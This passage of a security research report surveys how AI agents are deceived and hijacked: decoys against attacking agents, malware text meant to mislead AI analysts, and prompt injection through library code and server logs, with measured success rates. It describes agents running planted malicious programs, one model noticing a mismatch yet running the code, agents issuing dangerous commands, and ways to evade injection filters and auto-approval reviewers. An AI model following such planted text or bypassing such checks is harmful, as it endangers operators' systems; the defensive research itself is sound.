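Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried to remove that dependence. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans a set of decoys. Simple fixed software then watches each visitor. It treats visitors as confirmed attackers if they use a fake credential, open a decoy page or attack a part of the application that the plan marked as risky. From then on, it sends their requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own fake secret.

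On 40 web applications with critical vulnerabilities, the defence reduced successful attacks by Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. The researchers had designed the decoys after observing that model on those tasks, so they also tested the defence against a different attacker and on new tasks. The second attacker was ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies began using in the summer of 2026. It compromised 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to 0.

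In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy instead of the real application. The real application stays safe even if the intruder doesn't believe the deception, which is a practical advantage over the other defences. However, the software has to identify the attacker before the decisive request arrives and recognise the same attacker later. Roh and colleagues note that an attacker who changes identity would be treated as a new visitor. Their experiments gave each attacker a separate connection, which avoided this problem.

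A defender who knows about a weakness can fix it, so *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) measured how much deception adds beyond the fix, using a small, locally run model as the attacker. The model stole protected records in all 20 runs when a test server leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 runs after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the leak. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it identified the attacking client and cut it off in 19 runs.

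The position of the bait also mattered. In an earlier trial by Ghifiardi, a somewhat larger model ignored every decoy because the real leak gave it what it needed. This suggests placing bait where an attacker has to look, though the trial had only one run per type of decoy. Deception is still useful, because Mantis and Roh and colleagues' system both address weaknesses that the owner hasn't found or hasn't had time to fix.

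### Harm to legitimate agents

Security teams treat the use of a decoy as strong evidence of an intrusion because staff have no reason to touch one. AI agents make this assumption less reliable. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a fake one, used it instead and lost access. In another trial, a legitimate agent with a different model saw the same decoy and left it alone. Two trials with small models cannot show how common this error is, but they show that an agent can use a decoy without hostile intent.

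Ghifiardi keeps the response narrow and reversible. The test system blocked only the client that used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. That seems a sensible default, since a mistaken block does little harm to a legitimate user, while a real intruder still sets off the alarm.

Refusal triggers need a different answer because reading one is enough to stop an agent. Tracebit suggests that a company choose triggers that affect models it doesn't use. It adds that a helpful agent fixing a fault will usually read one particular secret, whereas an intruder lists them all. This distinction is plausible for routine maintenance but much weaker for an authorised penetration test, because a tester's agent also reads every secret it can find. The agents in Tracebit's trial had instructions to act as testers.

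An owner who uses both defences and testing agents therefore has to coordinate them, for instance by telling the testers in advance which secrets are decoys. Otherwise a trigger may halt the test without anyone noticing, or the owner's testing agent may believe the fake report that labels the real targets as canaries and leave them untested. Little is known yet about how often these defences disrupt normal use, and *AgentTrap* leaves measuring this to future work.

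### Intruders that expect deception

Once a defence is public, intruders can prepare for it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by hardening PentestGPT against CHeaT. A planted item deceived the original agent 84% of the time. A prompt that described the defence reduced this to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it useless as an attacker. The best compromise combined several detection methods by majority vote, which reduced the deception rate to 14% while rejecting 25% of harmless material. The researchers calculate that such an agent would still be deceived by at least one of ten planted items 78% of the time, assuming each item works independently.

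The trade-off was milder for some other models. With Llama 3.1, one protective prompt lowered the rate to 24%, while the agent rejected 21% of harmless material.

A more recent experiment was more favourable to intruders. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) told an attacking agent how to recognise known honeypots, and the share it identified correctly rose from 19% to 97%. It mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Without the advice, the agent collected nearly the same evidence but did not interpret it as a sign of deception.

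The two results are compatible, because the agents faced different kinds of deception. Cordeiro and colleagues used widely available honeypot programs whose known peculiarities an intruder can look up. CHeaT plants false statements in real systems, and a false log entry can look exactly like a true one. Off-the-shelf decoys are therefore likely to lose their value first, while decoys that a defender writes for one network should last longer. The work of Roh and colleagues supports this, because their custom decoys still worked on attackers that had been told in every run to distrust and verify convenient shortcuts.

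Suspicion may also make an intruder less effective. In Tracebit's earlier study, agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Tracebit notes that defenders can't exploit this directly, since they don't write the intruder's prompt. But an operator who adds such a warning to their agent's prompt may lose some attacks that would have succeeded, along with those that would have failed.

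Refusal triggers are easier to evade than false evidence, because an attacker can switch to a model that does not refuse. Schneier expects more attackers to switch as they start running models on their own machines. False evidence does not depend on refusals, but models can still adapt to it, though more slowly. Tracebit has already found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its own research to end up in their training data.

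In their 2024 work on Mantis, Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers will adjust, but argue that an attacker who needs a person to watch for traps has lost much of the benefit of automation. That was true of agents at the time. It applies less well to an agent such as Astra, which took much longer in Tracebit's account but usually reached an objective without help.

### Striking back at the attacker's machine

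A separate objection to active defence is that it acts on a computer the defender doesn't own. In its favour, a defender who controls the attacker's machine can learn who is behind the attack and may be able to stop a whole campaign, including attacks on other victims. To guard against mistakes, Mantis strikes only after a visitor has exploited a decoy.

That safeguard is limited because exploiting a decoy, though good evidence of an attack, doesn't show who owns the machine the attack came from. If an intruder runs the agent on a hijacked computer, a defender who counter-attacks breaks into another victim's computer. An authorised tester also exploits whatever they find, and a counter-attack on the tester's machine could expose records about other clients.

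Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged in the Mantis paper that legal and ethical concerns limit the use of hacking back, and they ran their tests only on isolated machines. They did not analyze any particular country's law. They also preferred the tarpit for a practical reason, since a careful attacker will run the agent in a sandbox where a counter-attack gains little. Two years later, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues wrote in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that taking over the attacker's machine is "not generally applicable" because it can count as hacking back.

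AgentTrap's capture of keys falls between the two kinds of defence. The defender runs nothing on the intruder's machine, and the agent itself sends the key. But the defender has tricked the agent into disclosing it, and the intruder may have stolen the key from someone else. Asking the company that issued the key to cancel it would be much easier to justify than using it to enter the account.

*Say Shibboleth* describes a way for defenders to gather some of the same intelligence without leaving their own systems. Its decoy services offer what looks like a valuable credential, but a visitor must first complete a revealing task, such as writing a short record of a proposed change. The defender then compares the wording with samples from known models. This picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Related tests of how the agent handles delays and hidden passwords identified the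 software around the model, out of four candidates, in 92% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents told to conceal their identity still gave useful clues through their writing. The method identifies the software behind an attack but not the people who launched it.

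## Malware written to mislead AI analysts

Malware authors plant text for the models that defenders use to examine suspicious files, much as the defenders in the previous section planted text for an intruder's agent. An author writes the whole file, but usually has to finish it without knowing who will examine it or with which model. Some authors want the model to call the file harmless, and others only want to stop the analysis. Researchers have found text written for each purpose in real malware, but there is little evidence that either kind has worked outside a test.

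### From a file to a verdict

A compiled program is machine code, which is hard for people to read and usually too long for a model to take in as raw bytes. Analysis software therefore extracts selected evidence for the model, as Choi, Jung and colleagues explain in *ALIBI* (2026).

In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tests a system of this kind on Windows and Linux programs. In the first stage, the system reads the file without running it. It lists the operating-system functions that the program calls, known as its imports, and looks for a digital signature. It also collects the file's *strings*, readable pieces of text such as web addresses, commands and product names. A set of matching rules flags features of known malware.

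MARS has two further stages, both optional. It can use Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, to reconstruct approximate source code from the machine code. It can also run the program in a virtual machine for 60 seconds and record its processes, file changes and network activity. All the evidence goes into one structured document, which the model uses to label the program as benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown.

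Each stage can miss something. Many malware authors pack their programs, compressing or encrypting the real code until it runs, so the file itself reveals little. A test run shows only what the program does in that environment. If the run fails, MARS marks the runtime evidence as unavailable so the model doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign that the program is harmless.

The model in MARS reads the evidence once and answers, whereas an agent can choose which part of the program to examine next. Check Point Research describes sessions in which a model uses a reverse-engineering tool, sometimes with permission to run commands on the analyst's machine. Besides giving a wrong verdict, as a model that answers once would, a deceived agent may skip the important function or run something harmful.

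Software packages are easier to examine because many contain source code. A scanner can paste a JavaScript or Python file, including the programmer's comments, straight into the model's prompt.

### What the malware's author controls

Malware authors can set most of the descriptive evidence as they like, because product names, version numbers, dates, unused strings and script comments have no effect on what a program does. Compilers discard comments, but text that the program stores as data can survive compilation and reappear in the decompiler's output.

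Evidence of behaviour is harder to fake than text in a file. A program that records keystrokes has to get them from the operating system, and its imports or code may show this. The author can hide the code by packing it, but packing is a warning sign. A valid signature from a company is also harder to fake than the company's name, because signing requires the company's private key or access to its signing process.

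Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, distinguishes who makes a record from who controls its contents. For example, a trustworthy monitoring tool may correctly record that a program sent a message over the network. The record is good evidence that the program sent something, but the malware's author wrote the message, so the analyst should not treat what it says as evidence or follow any instructions in it.

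The malware's author does not control the AI analyst's instructions, model or tools. Choi and colleagues assume the attacker can submit a file and see the verdict but cannot see the prompt.

### Malware that asks for a clean verdict

Skynet, the malware sample from June 2025 mentioned at the start of this report, contains instructions for AI models to abandon their task and answer that they found no malware. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis.

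The program seemed unfinished. It prepared resources that it never used, and it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thinks it was a test or one component of something larger, and can only guess why the author included the message.

In December 2025, Koi Security, a company that scans software packages, reported a similar attempt on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The package imitated an add-on for ESLint, a popular code-checking tool. Once installed, it stole settings where developers often store passwords and access keys. An unused string in the code combined an injected order to forget everything the reader knew with a false claim that the code was legitimate and tested.

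The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads since the package first appeared in February 2024. The package's long survival doesn't show that the string worked. An open-source security project identified an early version as malicious that same month, but npm left the package available, and vulnerability databases did not extend the warning to later versions. Koi Security, which has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a scanner that looks for such text, acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the string has fooled any tool.

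### Refusal triggers in the Shai-Hulud malware

Malware in the Shai-Hulud family steals software developers' credentials, and several versions use those credentials to spread through the packages the developers publish. The first version appeared in September 2025, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026). Its creators published the source code in May 2026, so other people may be behind later attacks.

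In June 2026, the security company Socket found a variant called Hades in packages on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Many of the packages were for bioinformatics. SC Media reports that the malicious script began with text asking a model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Socket's researchers took this as an attempt to make the model refuse. The text was in a comment, so it had no effect when the script ran.

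StepSecurity (2026) read the opening text differently, as an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Both readings may be right. Socket's analysis, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes fake system instructions alongside the forbidden content. A malware author who doesn't know which model will read the file has good reason to include both, since one model may obey the order and another may refuse to continue. None of these accounts describes a scanner that the text defeated, and Socket stressed that ordinary detection rules still worked.

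The best evidence of an effect comes from a related npm sample. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), a report for the security company JFrog, describes a file that began with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. Cohen gave the file to several models through chat windows, APIs, the coding agent Claude Code and software for running models locally.

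Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every way Cohen tried it. Gemini's safeguards blocked it through the API but not in the chat window, where Gemini identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

Cohen saw the blocked models produce partial answers that noted the suspicious code and the planted text, before a separate safety system replaced those answers with a refusal. Better malware analysis by the models would not have solved this problem, because the safety system withheld the result.

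Cohen tested one file and doesn't report how often each test was repeated, and the results depend on safeguards that providers change frequently. The results still show that text from malware in circulation could stop the analysis in widely used products, but not that any company accepted a malicious package as a result. That would depend on how the company's scanner handles a refusal.

Cohen and Zscaler both advise sending a refused file for further checks and never treating a refusal as a sign that the file is safe. Cohen suggests ordinary code analysis, a sandbox or a person. A second model would also have worked on this sample, since several models read it without difficulty. The planted text is useful evidence, because ordinary programs rarely contain text meant to manipulate an analyst.

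A Russia-aligned group later hid a fake request about nuclear weapons in a comment in a malicious script. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) named the technique. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), the public reports don't identify any model or product that it defeated. By October the practice was common enough that Fetterman surveyed it for Cisco's Talos threat-research group in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026), calling it "AI-analysis evasion".

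### Gaslight and its false error messages

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a different attempt to stop an analysis. Gaslight is malware for Macs that gives its operator remote control and can steal browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 38 false messages, formatted to look as though the analyst's software had produced them. They include security warnings and reports of expired access, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures. SentinelLABS believes the author wanted an agent to conclude that its session was failing and then abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

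Skynet contained instructions for the model, but much of Gaslight's text is false evidence about the agent's working conditions. An agent that believed its disk was full might sensibly stop without being told to. The agent can check such a claim because its operator's software can measure how much disk space and memory remain. That software has to report errors through a channel the file can't write to. If real errors and strings extracted from the file reach the model as similar text, the model has to guess which is which.

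SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on a model. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected the sample when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but this doesn't show whether the messages work, because conventional engines of this kind look for known code and features and don't interpret the messages as statements about the engines' own condition.

### Filters for planted text

A defender can try to remove planted text before it reaches the model. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School built attacks on a reverse-engineering agent, then tested filters that do this.

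The first study, *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026), connected an agent to Ghidra and gave it four small, harmless programs with planted text. The researchers searched automatically for wording that would deceive Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on one graphics processor. The agent then described all four programs incorrectly. For example, it reported that a program printed a series of numbers when it actually printed a greeting. The same four files deceived the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

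The larger model detected some of the conflicting evidence. It listed the greeting among the program's strings but left it out of its conclusion. With another file, it misidentified text from the real program as a remnant of older code. Crawford and colleagues say that a human analyst would easily spot the planted text, and that nobody yet knows whether the attack works on leading commercial models or on complex malware.

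In the follow-up, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) prepared 20 attacks. All 20 worked on Qwen3-8B and 13 worked on GPT-OSS-120B. The first filter searched for a fixed pattern shared by the attacks. After the researchers reformatted the text, the filter missed all 20 attacks, of which 8 still worked on Qwen3-8B and 10 on GPT-OSS-120B.

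The second filter was a small neural network trained to recognise planted text. It flagged all 20 files, in both the original and the reformatted versions, when given a list of their strings. On the decompiler's output, it flagged only 15 of 24 functions in the original files. A filter therefore has to be tested on every kind of output that reaches the model. On a separate test set, about one in six of this filter's alarms was false.

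Crawford and McClure then tested an adaptive attacker, using a search program that rewrote the planted text until it passed the filter and still misled the agent. This succeeded for all 20 programs when the filter checked the strings, and for 13 of 20 when it checked the decompiled functions. Malware authors would usually find this harder because the search used the filter's scores. But an author who buys the same security product might do nearly as well, so a filter that anyone can test in private offers limited protection.

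### A false identity in the file

A filter for injected commands doesn't address false evidence, which Choi and colleagues tested in *ALIBI*. They added text to malicious files to claim that each was part of a legitimate security product. The text offered an innocent explanation for the suspicious evidence, which stayed visible, and gave the model no orders. The explanation could be plausible because security software does watch other programs and protect itself from removal.

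The researchers began with 50 malicious Windows files. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of them malicious before any text was added, and those 35 became the main test set. Adding direct orders to ignore the analyst's instructions changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, while adding the false identity changed 30. The failure of direct orders agrees with Skynet's failure a year earlier. The two test results suggest that resistance to injected orders gives little protection against false evidence.

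The researchers gave the same files to two newer models, and also tried a version of the story on 40 malicious Linux files.

| Model | Windows files called benign, of 35 | Windows files not called malicious, of 35 | Linux files called benign, of 40 | Linux files not called malicious, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

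GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never labeled a modified file benign, but they often labeled one "suspicious". That can still help an attacker, because busy analysts usually examine the files with the most serious verdicts first. Both models also reported less confidence in some verdicts that stayed the same, a change that would not be visible in a system that records only labels. For files still labeled malicious, confidence fell by an average of 0.07 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

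The Windows figures for these two models probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts and counted every verdict below "malicious" as a downgrade. GPT-5.5 Pro rated some files suspicious both with and without the added text, so the text can't have caused those verdicts.

The story worked less well on Linux because many of the samples looked little like a company's security software. They resembled programs that take over small internet-connected devices. When Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the story, it made a similar comparison by checking whether the imports matched the claimed product. It also noted that legitimate products rarely contain text defending the product to an analyst.

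*ALIBI* is strong evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that is the oldest of the three models. The researchers fixed the text in advance, so an attacker who tuned it to each file might do better. They also didn't run the modified files to confirm that the malware still worked, but inferred this from having left its code and imports unchanged.

### Checking the claim instead of warning the model

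Choi and colleagues next added a warning to the prompt. It told Gemini that a file's author controls its strings and metadata, and that the model must verify any claims a file contained about itself. In a new run on the same 35 malicious files, the number of benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15, which is still 42.9% of the files. The test included no legitimate software, so it doesn't show whether the warning also made the model more likely to call harmless programs malicious.

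The prompt asked the model to verify claims but gave it few ways to do so. The researchers therefore propose that the extraction software check each claim first. For example, it could compare a company name in the strings with the name on the digital signature and mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. The model would then have a result that the malware's author did not write. The researchers have not yet built or tested this version.

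Malicious packages can also carry valid signatures. Zscaler describes a May 2026 attack in which the attackers took over a project's automated build system and published 84 malicious package files with valid signed records of their origin. The records correctly identified the build system, but the attackers controlled it. Passing a signature check is therefore weaker evidence that a package is safe than failing one is that something is wrong.

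Another option is to take the final verdict away from the model. In one version of MARS, the model only lists its findings, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then calculates a score:

*S* = Σ *w* × *m*

Here *w* is the weight of a finding's category and *m* is a multiplier for its severity. A sign that the program will run each time the computer starts has a weight of 2.0. At severity 4 the multiplier is 1.25, so this finding adds 2.5 to the score. If the total reaches a threshold, the system labels the file malicious. Analysts can see which findings led to the label, and they can change the weights without running the model again.

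The formula is more transparent, but it was less accurate than direct verdicts for all six models Choi tested on 1,195 files, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. When Choi removed the fields that list common warning signs, the amount of missed malware also increased more with the formula than with direct verdicts. The formula may not stop a false identity either, because signs of a harmless program, such as a known publisher, have a weight of –1.5. A false publisher name could therefore lower the score if the model accepted it.

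### RARE-Bench and three ways to misuse evidence

Santos-Grueiro's benchmark, RARE-Bench, covers three errors that can occur in an analysis even when the tools read the file correctly. In each, the system gives a piece of text an unjustified role.

In *authority confusion*, the agent treats text from the file as though the analyst had written it. The file might contain a suggestion to skip the network checks, and the agent skips them. In *evidence confusion*, the agent accepts a claim on weak support, or counts several views of one item as independent confirmation. In *tainted-state promotion*, it treats an early guess as an established fact. It may note that a program possibly belongs to a known malware family, then later read the note and report the family as confirmed.

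Real malware has no version without the misleading content to compare with, so Santos-Grueiro wrote small, harmless programs and compiled each one with and without such content. Both versions pass the same behavioural checks, and he used matched controls to test whether harmless extra text has a similar effect. Some programs contain inactive imitations of malicious features, but none steals anything.

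The main experiment tested two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 programs, for a total of 40 cases. When the software mixed text from the program into the rest of the prompt, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 cases. They never did so with the clean versions of the programs. Marking the program's text as data and separating it from the analyst's instructions reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 cases.

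RARE-Guard, the defence in the same paper, ran outside the model and checked each proposed action against what the analyst had permitted. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions and approved all 40 matching requests that really came from the analyst. Text in the file could still influence the models, but it could no longer authorise an action. Even with approval, the models completed the analyst's task correctly in only 8 of those 40 cases.

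Santos-Grueiro compared two ways of checking claims in the same draft reports. The first checked whether each cited record was relevant and strong enough, and counted every record separately. It confirmed a false claim in 23 of 40 cases. The second applied the same standard but counted records from the same origin as one, and it confirmed no false claims. Both methods accepted all 40 claims that had proper support.

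### Three tools reporting one string

Suppose a program contains a string that names a password-stealing feature, and some of its code refers to that string, but nothing in the program steals passwords. Ghidra shows the string in its reconstructed code, and two other tools, r2pipe and angr, also report it. The model receives the three records and writes that three tools agree the program steals passwords.

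Suppose also that the system requires at least two suitable records before it confirms a capability. The simple method counts three records and confirms the claim. RARE-Guard keeps a separate table that links each record to its location in the program. All three records link to the same location, so RARE-Guard counts them as one and leaves the claim unconfirmed. If a monitor later recorded the program opening the password store, RARE-Guard would count that as a second record because it came from a different event.

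The model cites records by number, and software outside the model looks up their origins in a table, so the model can't create this separation by asserting it. The method depends on that table being complete, because RARE-Guard can't detect a shared origin that nobody recorded.

Santos-Grueiro tested this situation with the three real tools on 16 further programs and the same two models. The simple method confirmed the false claim in all 32 cases, and grouping by origin confirmed it in none. In half of the cases, the three records came from exactly the same location. In the other 16, they came from different locations but shared a source further back, and grouping by location alone still confirmed the false claim every time.

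With records from only one tool at a time, the simple method never confirmed the false claim on the eight programs tested. But a single tool isn't a better choice, because the system can then miss true claims. It accepted all 16 with Ghidra but only 5 of 16 with angr. Using several tools gives the system more evidence, as long as it tracks which results overlap.

The checks also had to cover the final report. In all 32 cases, the model repeated the false claim in a free-text answer that the checking software didn't control. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by producing the report only from claims that had already passed through the check.

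### How far the RARE-Bench results extend

The high rates come from programs and claims that Santos-Grueiro designed to expose particular errors. The effect was much weaker in an earlier, broader study with 30 programs and four models. Without special protection, the models adopted the planted claim or action in 38 of 480 adversarial cases (7.9%), and the difference between clean and adversarial programs was too small to distinguish from chance. Many answers were also too unclear to score.

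The unsafe action didn't reappear in the later test with real tools either. The planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the action. RARE-Guard therefore had nothing to block, so the test provides little evidence about the action check.

Grouping by origin solves only one kind of evidence problem. In the test with three tools, the system also confirmed the false claim in 6 of the 32 cases that used clean programs (16 programs, each tested with two models), and grouping changed none of those decisions. The benchmark doesn't measure how often real malware exploits any of these errors, and Santos-Grueiro didn't test agents that plan their own long investigations.

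The evidence is thinnest on whether RARE-Guard keeps old guesses from being treated as facts. It stores each note with its status, so that a guess remains a guess until new evidence supports it. In a test with eight programs, all 16 stored guesses kept their status when a model read them again. But neither model tried to turn a guess into a fact without new evidence, even when the software removed the status labels, so the test doesn't show whether RARE-Guard would have prevented this.

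## Code and logs that attack the agent inspecting them

A malware analyst suspects the file from the start, but agents also inspect material that people usually trust, such as a popular code library or a company's own server logs. Many of these agents can run commands, so an outsider who wrote part of that material may not only cause a wrong verdict but also get the agent to run the outsider's program on the operator's machine or weaken the system it is supposed to protect.

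### The Friendly Fire demonstration

Developers build much of their software from open-source libraries, free collections of code that other people write and update. Intruders sometimes slip malicious changes into a library, so companies now ask coding agents to check libraries before using them. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on agents doing this job.

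The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both were standard installations with one optional setting switched on, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. In these settings, a model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without the user's approval.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program that looked like part of the project's routine security checks. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents concluded that the program was part of the task and ran it without asking the user. An attacker could use this access to steal files or keys, but the demonstration only showed that the agents would run the program.

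Several safeguards failed. The agents inspected the program and judged it harmless, and the automatic approval let the command through. Claude Code warns users before trusting a folder with certain configuration files, but the attack didn't need those files. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found any. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

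Milanov and Khlaaf call the attack prompt injection, but it relies heavily on false evidence, because the planted files make a malicious program look like a normal tool. In an earlier, blunter attempt, the maintainer of another library planted an instruction to delete code, but Claude Code detected it and stopped.

The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. The demonstration shows that the attack works on widely used products, but the researchers used only one library and give no success rate, saying only that they repeated it "numerous times, with success". According to The Hacker News (2026), no real attacker was known to have used it. NVIDIA had already presented a similar attack on developers' machines at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

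### What the makers claim for automatic approval

Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. There was no patch at the time, and the researchers don't believe a better model would solve the problem.

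A month later, Anthropic made auto mode, the setting that Friendly Fire depends on, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two checks. A detector scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. A second model then reviews the riskier commands before they run. It receives the user's request and the agent's commands, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's reasoning, so text in those files can't influence it directly. This design may be a weakness in a case like Friendly Fire, because the reviewer receives a request for security testing and a command that appears to run a security check, which give it little evidence that anything is wrong.

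Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts by the company Trajectory Labs succeeded against three newer models in auto mode. One of the three was Sonnet 5, which Milanov and Khlaaf had deceived in Friendly Fire. The two results are compatible, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks developed against an older model, while Milanov and Khlaaf built theirs around one job. The test is also weak evidence of what auto mode adds, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off.

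Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Friendly Fire's command looked routine, so these figures don't show how often either would have stopped it. But they support the AI Now Institute's claim that human approval is weak protection when requests are frequent.

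OpenAI had tested Auto-review before Friendly Fire. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Auto-review rejected 99.3% of artificial injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads. They also found ways to mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

Anthropic has been less consistent in describing its own product. Willison (2026), a blog post on the new default, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we’ve pretty much mitigated every attack". Security researcher Johann Rehberger later used a different method to get Claude Code to run hostile code in 60% to 80% of attempts in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that this was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode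 a convenience feature with a best-effort check and "not a security guarantee". Anyone who inspects hostile code would be safer relying on this second description.

### How outsiders get text into a company's logs

Companies also use agents to diagnose faults in their computer systems. After an alarm, the agent reads the *telemetry*, which includes event logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system. It looks for the cause, then proposes or carries out a repair. Engineers tend to trust telemetry because their own software writes it.

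The software that writes a log often copies in what a visitor typed. For example, if someone enters a username that doesn't exist, the error log may record the name to help engineers find the problem. A visitor who types a sentence instead of a name can get that sentence into the log without any special access. Repeated errors may also set off the alarm that starts the agent.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used this route to plant a false explanation for a fault along with a harmful repair. One such repair replaced a program with an older version that had a known security hole. The attackers in their tests knew only what any visitor could find out about the target.

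The researchers attacked three practice applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents adopted the harmful repair in 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because the only visitor input it recorded was web addresses, which garbled the planted text.

A run counted as a successful attack if the agent proposed the harmful repair, even if nobody carried it out. A person who has to approve repairs might still catch the mistake. But the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the proposal more convincing.

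The researchers injected orders in ten standard phrasings, and the agent never adopted the repair. In more than half of those runs, it identified the text as malicious. But as with Friendly Fire, the attack succeeded when the harmful action looked like a sensible way to do the job.

### LogJack and the instruction not to fix anything

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes a broader test, run in April with eight models and five kinds of cloud records. The test set contained 32 records with planted commands and 10 harmless records. The agents could read records and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it ran. The test ran each model on each record five times under each prompt.

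One prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, while another required it to report its findings without executing any fixes.

| Model | Issued the planted command when allowed to fix | Issued any dangerous command when allowed to fix | Issued the planted command when told not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
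| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of the planted commands would have let the attacker run code on the company's systems. Six of the eight models issued at least some of these commands when allowed to fix problems, while the two Claude models never did.

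The column for any dangerous command doesn't measure only the attack's effect, because some models issued such commands without an attacker. With harmless records, Llama did so in 44% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 18%, which for Opus was slightly more often than with the planted text. Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands only when the planted text was present, so the text probably influenced it, even though Sonnet never issued the planted command. The figures are also rough because Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and didn't validate the method.

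Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Telling the agent not to fix anything worked well for seven of the eight models, but it rules out automatic repair. For companies that only want a diagnosis, Shah recommends removing the tools that make changes. An agent that can only read can't execute a planted command, whichever model it uses. But it can still include the harmful repair in its report, and an engineer may carry it out.

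### Filters that miss text in logs

Cloud providers sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Shah found that Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each flagged only one of the 32 planted texts when they appeared in logs, and Google's flagged none. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools, so Shah couldn't score it on this test.

The filters did recognise the same texts without the log formatting. Shah thinks the surrounding timestamps, service names and error reports made the texts look like normal operational advice. Google told Shah that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover ways around its safety filters.

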